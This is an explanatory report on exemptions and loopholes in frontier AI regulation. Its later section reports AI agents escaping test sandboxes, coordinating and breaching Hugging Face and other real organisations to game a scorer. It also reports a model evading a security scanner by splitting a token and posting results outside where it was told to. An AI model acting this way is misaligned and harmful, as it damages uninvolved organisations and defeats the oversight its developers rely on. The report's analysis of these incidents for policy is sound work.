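# Legal Loopholes in AI Regulation and the Arguments For and Against Closing Them

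## How AI laws decide what they cover

AI regulation is the law governing how organisations develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. Since 2024 the European Union and three US states have also passed rules for developers of the most capable general models, usually called frontier models, which are used in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Among other things, the rules require these developers to publish how they manage the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents to a public authority.

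No AI law covers everything a developer does. An exemption excludes an activity, a model or a developer from some or all of a law's duties. Critics call some exemptions loopholes, but that term expresses a judgement. A trigger is the event or property that makes a duty begin, such as a model's release or the amount of computation used to develop it. Most triggers apply at a particular point in a model's life cycle.

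### The life of a frontier model

To create an AI model, a developer starts with a training run, passing an enormous body of text, code and images through a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Thousands of chips gradually change these numbers until the network predicts the data well. Shorter rounds of training follow. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. The result is a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

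Testing overlaps with the later part of training. The developer measures what the model can do and checks whether it will help with tasks such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a weapon. Outside evaluators sometimes get early access to do the same.

Internal use means running a model only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment and separates it from development, because the system is already doing work for the company. The paper's examples include Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic can connect to its own code and infrastructure. The internal version of a model may differ from the one that customers later receive. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission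 to start training runs. Internal use can begin long before release and continue after it, and some models are never released.

Releasing a model makes it available to outsiders. Usually the developer keeps the model's weights, or trained parameters, on computers it controls, and customers pay to send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers can also release a model in stages. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced it would give its Mythos model to selected partners first, so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattack before wider availability.

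A downstream modifier is someone who further trains or alters a model after another organisation has released it. In distillation, a developer creates a new model by training a "student" on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model. The original developer also keeps changing its model, and inside a company these changes may be continuous, with no numbered versions. Kwon and Casper point out that this makes it hard to say when a new assessment should be due.

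### Four questions of scope

Drafters of a law for such models must decide which activity triggers it, which models and developers it covers, and whether how a model is released matters.

In choosing which activities to cover, the EU AI Act follows the pattern of European product law, in which duties attach when goods reach the market. Its main trigger is "placing on the market", which means first making a model or system available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. For example, a company does this when it opens a new chatbot to customers in France. Another trigger, "putting into service", means supplying an AI system for first use, including for the provider's own use in the Union. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces both definitions from the consolidated text. The provider is the person or body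 that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name.

The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A chatbot with its interface and filters is an AI system, and the trained network underneath is a model. The Act defines "putting into service" only for systems.

A law can define which models it covers by purpose, generality, size or measured capability. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only finds tumours in X-ray images therefore doesn't qualify, although a medical product that contains it may fall under other parts of the Act. The Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. American state laws use size as the criterion, while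 the federal testing framework of 2026 uses capability, measured by a secret test of skill in cyberattack and defence.

A law may also sort developers, most often by revenue. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A start-up that trains a frontier model and had $40 million in revenue last year must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving such facts as the release date, languages and intended uses. It does not have to write the detailed safety framework required of a large developer. The type of organisation can matter too. The Act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in New York State to the extent that they do academic research on AI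 models.

AI laws can cover developers based outside the jurisdictions that passed them. The EU AI Act applies to providers who place models on the Union market, wherever they are based. The American laws are state laws, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they effectively reach every major frontier developer in the world, because each has users in California, New York or Illinois.

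How a developer releases a product affects coverage mainly when the licence is open. The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. For example, the Act does not cover a hobbyist who publishes a free, open-source program for sorting holiday photographs. It has separate provisions for open-weight models, which it distinguishes from AI systems.

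A single statute can have different triggers for different duties. In New York, the short report is due by the time the developer makes a new model available to third parties. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, even if nobody outside the company has used the model involved.

### Training compute and the two thresholds

In these laws, a model's size means its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations the developer used to train it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a decimal point. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and measures a chip's speed.) The thresholds below concern training compute, not inference compute, which a trained model uses to produce answers or carry out tasks.

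A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies or presumes high capability. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The state laws use 10^26, ten times as much. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, had already used the higher figure as the threshold above which developers had to report to the federal government.

Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a leading AI chip of 2023, would reach the 10^25 threshold in less than twelve days and the 10^26 threshold in almost four months. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their peak rate. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a model at 10^25 would cost $7–10 million and one at 10^26 would cost $70–100 million. Harned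 was writing while California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that never became law, was still pending, so these figures are not a guide to current prices.

The two figures also have different legal effects. In the EU, a general-purpose model above 10^25 is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that bring it into the systemic-risk group. The European Commission can also place a model in that group on other grounds, and it can amend the threshold, as Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. New York makes the figure part of its definition of a frontier model, which is a general model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The senate-passed version of the Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has practically the same wording.

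A model can therefore meet the compute threshold in Europe but not the one in New York. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it in Paris and New York, the European presumption applies. But the model used less than a third of the compute that would make it a frontier model under New York's RAISE Act, so the act imposes no duties on the company because of it.

### The main instruments

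Five instruments recur in the debate over exemptions. The table gives their position in December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Date of effect | Enforcer | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; latest amendments in force since 27 July 2026 | In stages from 2025 to 2030; general-purpose model duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement framework since 2 August 2026 | European Commission for general-purpose models; national authorities for most AI systems | Placing a model or system on the EU market, or putting a system into service |
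| California SB 53 | In force; signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | State Attorney General | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; some duties begin at release |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in effect; final version signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | State Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers it | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in effect; signed July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | State Attorney General | As in California |
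| White House testing framework | Voluntary; completed August 2026, text not public | August 2026 | None | Federal finding that a participating developer's model has advanced cyber capabilities |

The European amendments known as the AI Omnibus did not change the wording of the definitions of "placing on the market", "putting into service" and "general-purpose AI model". They added a ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and a provision on detecting bias.

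California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act was the model for the other two states' laws. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026. The final version brought the statute closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

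Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as a duty with no equivalent in California or New York. The audit requirement applies only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), most of the law, including disclosure filings and whistleblower protections, takes effect in January 2027. The duties to undergo audits and publish a safety framework begin a year later. In both New York and Illinois, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Congress could preempt all three state laws, meaning displace them by statute.

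The White House framework is included in the table because it is influential, although it does not legally bind developers. It is based on Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to prepare a classified benchmark of cyber capability and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. The order expressly states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

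Officials went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August 2026. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would learn the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. The trigger in the table therefore comes from the June order, and the framework may be more specific.

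This framework, which concerns government testing before release, is separate from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, which is also voluntary, the companies undertake to police themselves with internal controls and outside auditors, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

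## When an exemption counts as a loophole, and how exemptions arise

Critics who call an exemption a loophole may mean at least four different things, which need different remedies.

### Four things people call loopholes

Sometimes "loophole" means a deliberate exemption that the speaker dislikes. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Governments wanted that exclusion, and legislators approved it knowing what it would do, so a critic who calls it a loophole is disagreeing with a policy. The remedy is to persuade legislators to vote differently.

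In other cases a company uses an exemption for a purpose its drafters did not have in mind. The EU AI Act exempts many developers of open-weight models from some documentation duties, on the theory that open projects already publish this information. Paul Keller, writing for the think tank Open Future, warned in *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) that companies could adopt an open licence just to avoid these duties and then document their models less well than closed competitors do. Here the drafters could keep the exemption but attach stricter conditions to it.

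A gap can also arise when an assumption behind a law no longer holds. Kwon and Casper trace the weak coverage of internal use to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger comes from use outside the company. An AI company that uses an unreleased model to work on the code for its successor doesn't fit those assumptions, so it can fall outside the rules without any clever reading of the law. Closing the gap means changing the conditions that trigger the rules.

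Finally, a law may contain an undefined term that a company can interpret for itself. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before they release a frontier model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither statute defines the word, which could refer to the length of use, its volume or how much the company relies on the results. Suppose 200 engineers use an unreleased model every day, but only to find bugs. The company decides whether that is extensive use until a regulator or court rules on it, though defining the word would solve most of the problem.

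### Creative compliance

Legal scholars have studied such manoeuvres for decades, mostly in tax and finance. The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet calls one of them creative compliance, which she defines as "using the letter of the law to defeat its spirit" (quoted in Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson, 2021, *Creative Non-compliance*). A creative complier obeys the rule and so risks no penalty, but the rule fails to achieve its aim.

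McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, describes how banks did this before the financial crisis. The first Basel accord, of 1988, required banks to hold capital as a cushion against losses and distinguished the safest capital, tier 1, from a weaker tier 2. Ordinary shares are the standard example of tier 1 because a bank never has to repay them. In 1989 a bank issued preference shares that were legally permanent, which supported a claim to tier 1 status, although their structure allowed redemption after five years. When American accounting rules tightened after Enron collapsed, another bank's researchers searched the new text for ways to keep activities off the balance sheet. They suggested, among other things, restructuring deals to fit an exclusion in the rules.

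McBarnet concludes that definitions with clear thresholds are especially useful to lawyers doing this work, and that using exemptions is a standard technique. Her evidence comes from documents and interviews with bankers, lawyers and executives over about 25 years. It shows how the practice works and how practitioners justify it, but not how common it is. Bank lawyers may also be unusually good at it.

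*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines the EU AI Act for similar opportunities, under the name "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion". The Act covers foreign providers partly so that companies can't escape it by moving abroad, but the paper argues that they can still find comparable ways to avoid it.

Buell (2011), in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, treats a change of behaviour in response to a law as evasion if the new conduct conflicts with the law's aim as much as the old conduct did. For example, a ban on a poisonous solvent has worked if a factory switches to a harmless one, but has failed if the factory switches to an equally poisonous one that the ban does not list.

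The legal scholar Leo Katz thinks this whole way of talking is mistaken. *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong* attacks what he calls the mismatch theory, which holds that loopholes exist because drafters cannot make a law's words fit its purpose exactly. Katz observes that devout people also look for ways around religious commandments. Some Jews hire a non-Jew to turn on the lights on the Sabbath, and they surely do not believe that God drafted the commandment badly. *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) instead explains loopholes by comparing legal rules with voting rules, which a shrewd chairman can manipulate by choosing the order of the votes. On this view, a lawyer who finds a loophole deserves no more blame than the chairman does. *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind It* (2023), by Katz and Alvaro Sandroni, offers a formal proof that all reasonable legal systems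 are open to extensive manipulation without lying or lawbreaking, and that rules against evasion can have only limited success.

Katz's argument is mainly about why loopholes exist and whether to blame the people who use them. It does not settle whether a given exemption leaves a dangerous activity unregulated. The proof does count against any promise that one more amendment will close the last loophole.

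### A test for loopholes

In this report, a loophole is a gap or exemption that lets conduct escape a law even though the conduct carries the risk the law was written to address. An exemption is a loophole for particular conduct if that conduct carries the risk named in the law and would fall within the law's stated purpose without the exemption. The company's motive does not matter, nor does how carefully the law was drafted.

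A rule's purpose has to come from the legislature's own text, because people tend to interpret it in their own favour. Meers and colleagues interviewed people in Britain during the 2020 lockdown and found that some who broke the rules insisted they were following the spirit of the rules. A company could make the same claim about a safety law, and a campaigner could read the law's purpose too broadly.

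Even an official statement of purpose can leave room for argument. Under the European Commission's *Article 1*, the EU AI Act is meant to ensure a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, improve the internal market, and support innovation. Defenders of the research exemption can therefore argue that it serves the Act's purpose. That is a good reason to have some exemption, but it does not show that every exempt activity is safe.

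Internal use is easier to test under California's law. Kwon and Casper note that the law lists loss of human control over a frontier model among its dangers, and that it requires large developers to assess the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. If a developer ran such a model throughout its research department but skipped the review because it decided this was not "extensive" use, the answer to both questions would be yes.

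The test alone is not enough to decide whether to close an exemption. Closing a loophole may do more harm than it prevents, and an exemption that is not a loophole may still be bad policy.

### Military and national-security uses

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* gives the full wording.

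The official reasons appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, an introductory passage that explains the law's provisions. According to the recital, national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU's founding treaties, and international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. The military reason goes back to an early draft by Slovenia, which held the presidency of the Council of member-state governments in the second half of 2021. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) quotes that part of the draft.

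The recital also covers mixed uses. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the system falls within the Act. If an army lends a purely military system to the police, even temporarily, the police must make sure that it complies. If an army adopts a civilian system, the Act does not apply to the army's use of it.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Act's national-security exclusion, Article 2(3), conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court limited the national-security exception to purely governmental activity, so EU rules apply once a state imposes duties on private companies in an area of EU law. Article 2(3) does not make that distinction. Civil-society groups fear that governments will extend the exclusion to uses such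 as border control, and the member states have no common definition of national security.

Vogiatzoglou nevertheless doubts that the exclusion will matter much in practice. Security agencies often depend on industry for their AI systems, and to use the exclusion, a supplier that also sells to the police would need a second version that does not comply with the Act. EU data-protection law also still applies to many of these systems.

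A system that selects targets or tracks a population plainly endangers safety and fundamental rights, so the answer to the test's first question is yes. For a genuinely military system, the answer to the second is no, because the treaties leave military matters to the member states and the Act was never meant to cover them. The core of Article 2(3) is therefore a deliberate exemption. But if a government classed an ordinary border-control tool as national security, the exemption would become a loophole for that tool. A regulator who could show that border police also used the tool for ordinary law enforcement would not need new legislation, because the Act already covers systems used that way.

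### A research model that someone later sells

The EU AI Act also excludes AI systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Castro, in *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*, calls this a loophole because a university could publish a model under an open licence and a company could then use it commercially without following the safety rules that the EU considers necessary.

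Suppose a university laboratory trains a system to recommend treatments and a hospital supplier later sells it. The sale has the same risks as that of any other medical AI system, and both the Act's purpose and its rules cover it. According to Recital 25, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the research exclusion does not stop the Act from applying when someone markets a system or puts it into service as a result of the research. The supplier must therefore meet whatever duties apply to that product.

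The loophole Castro describes is thus smaller than he suggests, but a timing problem remains. The laboratory may have made the important choices about data and testing before any duty existed, and the supplier may be unable to reconstruct them.

### Staying just under a threshold

A developer might plan to train a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the European threshold, but then train it with 9 × 10^24 because a smaller model is cheaper to build and run. The presumption of systemic risk would not apply to the smaller model.

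If the smaller model is also less capable of causing large-scale harm, nothing has gone wrong. If better training methods have made it just as dangerous as the model the company first planned, both answers are yes and the threshold has a loophole, even though the company only wanted to save money. Buell would look at the developer's state of mind, since he thinks the law should identify people who act to evade it. Motive would be difficult to establish here, because a smaller training run always saves money and the company can always give that reason. Testing the model's capabilities would be more useful. The European Commission's power to designate models on other grounds allows for such a test, but New York's definition of a frontier model does not.

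The incentive to stay below a regulatory threshold is not always harmful. *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016) describes the law professor's proposal that regulators should sometimes design loopholes on purpose to steer companies towards useful inventions. Burk says that for this to work, innovating must cost the company less than literal compliance, lobbying or breaking the law. A compute threshold might encourage developers to do more with less computation, which would save energy but also produce capable small models that the threshold misses.

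The best evidence that companies respond to such lines comes from other fields. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French companies, which face many additional labour laws once they reach 50 employees, including a requirement to set up a works council. Using data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007, they found a bulge of companies just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at the line. They then modelled how large the companies would have become without the laws. They found the burden equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Their main estimate of the cost to the economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

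The study gives reason to expect some avoidance wherever a small adjustment removes a costly duty. A developer planning a training run of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP could get below the European threshold by cutting its compute by about one per cent. One planning 5 × 10^25 would have to cut four-fifths, and its model would probably be much weaker than its competitors'. The French percentages do not carry over to AI, because they reflect the cost of French labour law to thousands of companies. Few developers train models near the compute thresholds, too few for a bulge to stand out clearly. Governments can also check a company's payroll more easily than the compute used in a training run.

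### Why AI laws contain exemptions

Some exemptions came with the product-law template that the European Commission used when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That template suits goods such as toys, which pose little danger before they are sold and which inspectors can buy in a shop. Product law also regulates goods according to their intended purpose, so it fits general-purpose AI badly, because such AI has no single purpose. The Slovenian presidency's 2021 draft therefore provided that making a general-purpose system available would not by itself trigger any duty, according to the timeline in Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*. A company that used the system for a high-risk purpose would have to comply, but its original developer would not.

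The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published an objection by the legal scholar Lilian Edwards. She argued that the company at the end of the supply chain would probably have no access to the training data and no power to make the developer change the system. France, which held the EU Council presidency next, put general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk purposes back into the draft.

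Other exemptions protect research. Before the final negotiations, Open Future and a group of open-source developers proposed exempting research and development from the new duties. The 2023 deal followed that suggestion for work before a model's release. Researchers were concerned that a team experimenting with dozens of prototypes could hardly prepare product documentation for each one.

Many exemptions come from bargaining. A legislator may accept an exemption in return for a vote, or a governor may demand one before signing a bill. The three histories below show how much the results of such bargaining can vary.

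### The EU negotiations of late 2023

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared. It wanted to impose duties on developers of "foundation models", its term for large general models. Its exemption for open-source components did not cover these models. Hugging Face, GitHub and other organisations had asked Parliament to remove that restriction.

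Negotiations with the Council followed. At meetings on 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested two tiers of rules. All foundation models would need documentation and testing, and those with significant impact would face heavier duties, such as outside audits. A Commission source said size could be a criterion. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They had companies to protect, and Castro notes that many of Europe's more successful AI start-ups had released open-source models.

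The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, according to European Sources Online. The Parliament kept binding duties, and the deal kept the tiers, with the threshold between them at 10^25 FLOP. Providers of open-source models below the threshold were exempt from most of the duties, but still had to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. France still considered the threshold too low and the rule on copyright transparency too broad, but it gave way early in 2024, and the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously.

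Keller had supported the tiers and argued that they made the negotiators' additional open-source exemption unnecessary. He said small open projects could easily meet the basic documentation duties, which described good practice anyway.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Some of its duties applied before training began, so a developer could not avoid them by keeping a model private. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others that performed similarly. Amendments narrowed this to models that also cost more than $100 million to train, which reassured start-ups and exempted cheaper models that might perform just as well.

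In August an Assembly committee made further changes to the bill, several of them in response to Anthropic. It dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm occurred. It also protected anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning another developer's model. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI and Meta remained opposed.

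The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards whether or not a system operated in a high-risk setting. The first objection was partly a complaint about a loophole, and amendments meant to win support for the bill had strengthened that objection. But the veto left the large models free of the bill's duties as well. Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency and keeps the compute threshold.

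### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. That version identified large developers by how much they spent on computation and prohibited them from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

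A governor of New York can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards, as Governor Kathy Hochul did in December 2025. Her office proposed replacing much of the bill's text with California's, and it settled the main changes with the legislature before she signed. The legislature enacted the amendments in early 2026. They defined a large developer by its revenue instead of its spending on computation, removed the prohibition on unreasonably risky releases, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

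New York did, however, keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, while California allows 15 days. Kwon and Casper also note that New York, unlike California, requires large developers to file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. The filings will therefore show the state which companies the law covers, but not which models they run internally.

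## Harm from models that have not been released

Many duties in AI law begin when a developer releases a model. Critics argue that this is too late, because a model can harm people outside the company before its release. They say that developers have their most capable models before anyone else can use them, and run them internally with fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than the versions customers get.

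Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares harm from unreleased models to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground. He spoke to Transformer for *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an article about two events that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The more serious was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

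### The Hugging Face breach

The attackers were AI agents running inside OpenAI. AI agents are models connected to tools so that they can carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

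OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. The other was a research model of similar scale, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, that OpenAI never intended to release. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a piece of secret data, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to know the most the models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. To contain the agents, it ran them in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, without direct internet access.

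Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

Agents got out of their sandboxes through a shared service that supplied software packages. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on the service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this at about that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet early on 8 July.

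Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands in the tests, found an improvised message board on the package service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that cheated by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the flags, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up any such check. On either account, the agents tried to get a better score by attacking a company that had not agreed to take part in the test. Many joined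 in even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal secrets and then to run the agents' commands. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to having administrative access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never reached the live service. Agents also used a stranger's account at a storage company and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider.

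Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It announced on 16 July that it had told law enforcement about an attack by an unknown party, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert that agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI concluded only then, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

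The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the seven questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could not run the research model themselves. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of it. Their estimates of how many agents took part are fairly solid because they rest on the message board itself and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI's explanation of why its safeguards failed has had no comparable outside check, because the investigation did not cover it.

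### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs. It found three cases of a Claude model breaking into a real organisation's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

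Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise, downloading user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so that it was online. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the system as real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

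Anthropic at first called these cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that judgement. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real, it generally continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model stopped, but this may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers in that case had given the model internet access on purpose.

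The other event in the Transformer article involved an unreleased OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had announced in May that the model disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff used it. In one exercise, they told it to post its results only to the company's messaging system. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another case, it split a login token into fragments to get past a security scanner. OpenAI suspended internal use, built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of checking each action separately, and then restored limited access.

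### How well the argument holds

These events support the claim that developers have their strongest models before the public does, although the lead varies. When OpenAI first disclosed the breach, it described the research model as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But Anthropic's internal research model was only about as capable as Mythos 5.

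The evidence that internal models run with fewer safeguards is stronger, because OpenAI measured their effect. In preliminary experiments, it repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that its customers' coding agents use, and the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on coding by its own staff, and less on research tests.

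Whether internal models have wider access depends on whether access means how many people can use the model or which systems it can reach. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model, far fewer than would use a public product. But its agents shared a service with thousands of others and broke through it into the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no connection to its sensitive systems, which shows that companies can use models internally without giving them wide access.

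The incidents show that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. The incidents provide much less evidence about harm on the scale that frontier AI laws are mainly meant to prevent.

The claim that release is too late is correct for any duty that begins when a particular model is released. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model, so such a duty would never have begun. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because the developer of a public model may have met every duty for the version it sells and still run the same model with its filters off.

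But a law can place duties on the developer instead, requiring a company that has trained one large model to manage the risks of everything it runs internally. California's review of "extensive" internal use partly does this. A duty that applies before release helps only if it requires the right thing. OpenAI received alerts on 27 June and 5 July and could have kept the tests switched off. A duty to publish a safety policy would probably not have changed its decisions, whereas a duty to halt a test after agents escape might have. OpenAI itself estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This suggests that the harm was preventable and that preventing it required action well before any release.

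### Models that help to build their successors

An unreleased model can also cause harm through the models it helps build. Suppose a developer uses an internal model to write training code, produce training examples and check the results. An error or sabotage in that work could affect the next model, which the developer then releases to millions of people. Sabotage could be as small as changing a few numbers in an experiment, and researchers would find it hard to detect because they don't know in advance what the right result is.

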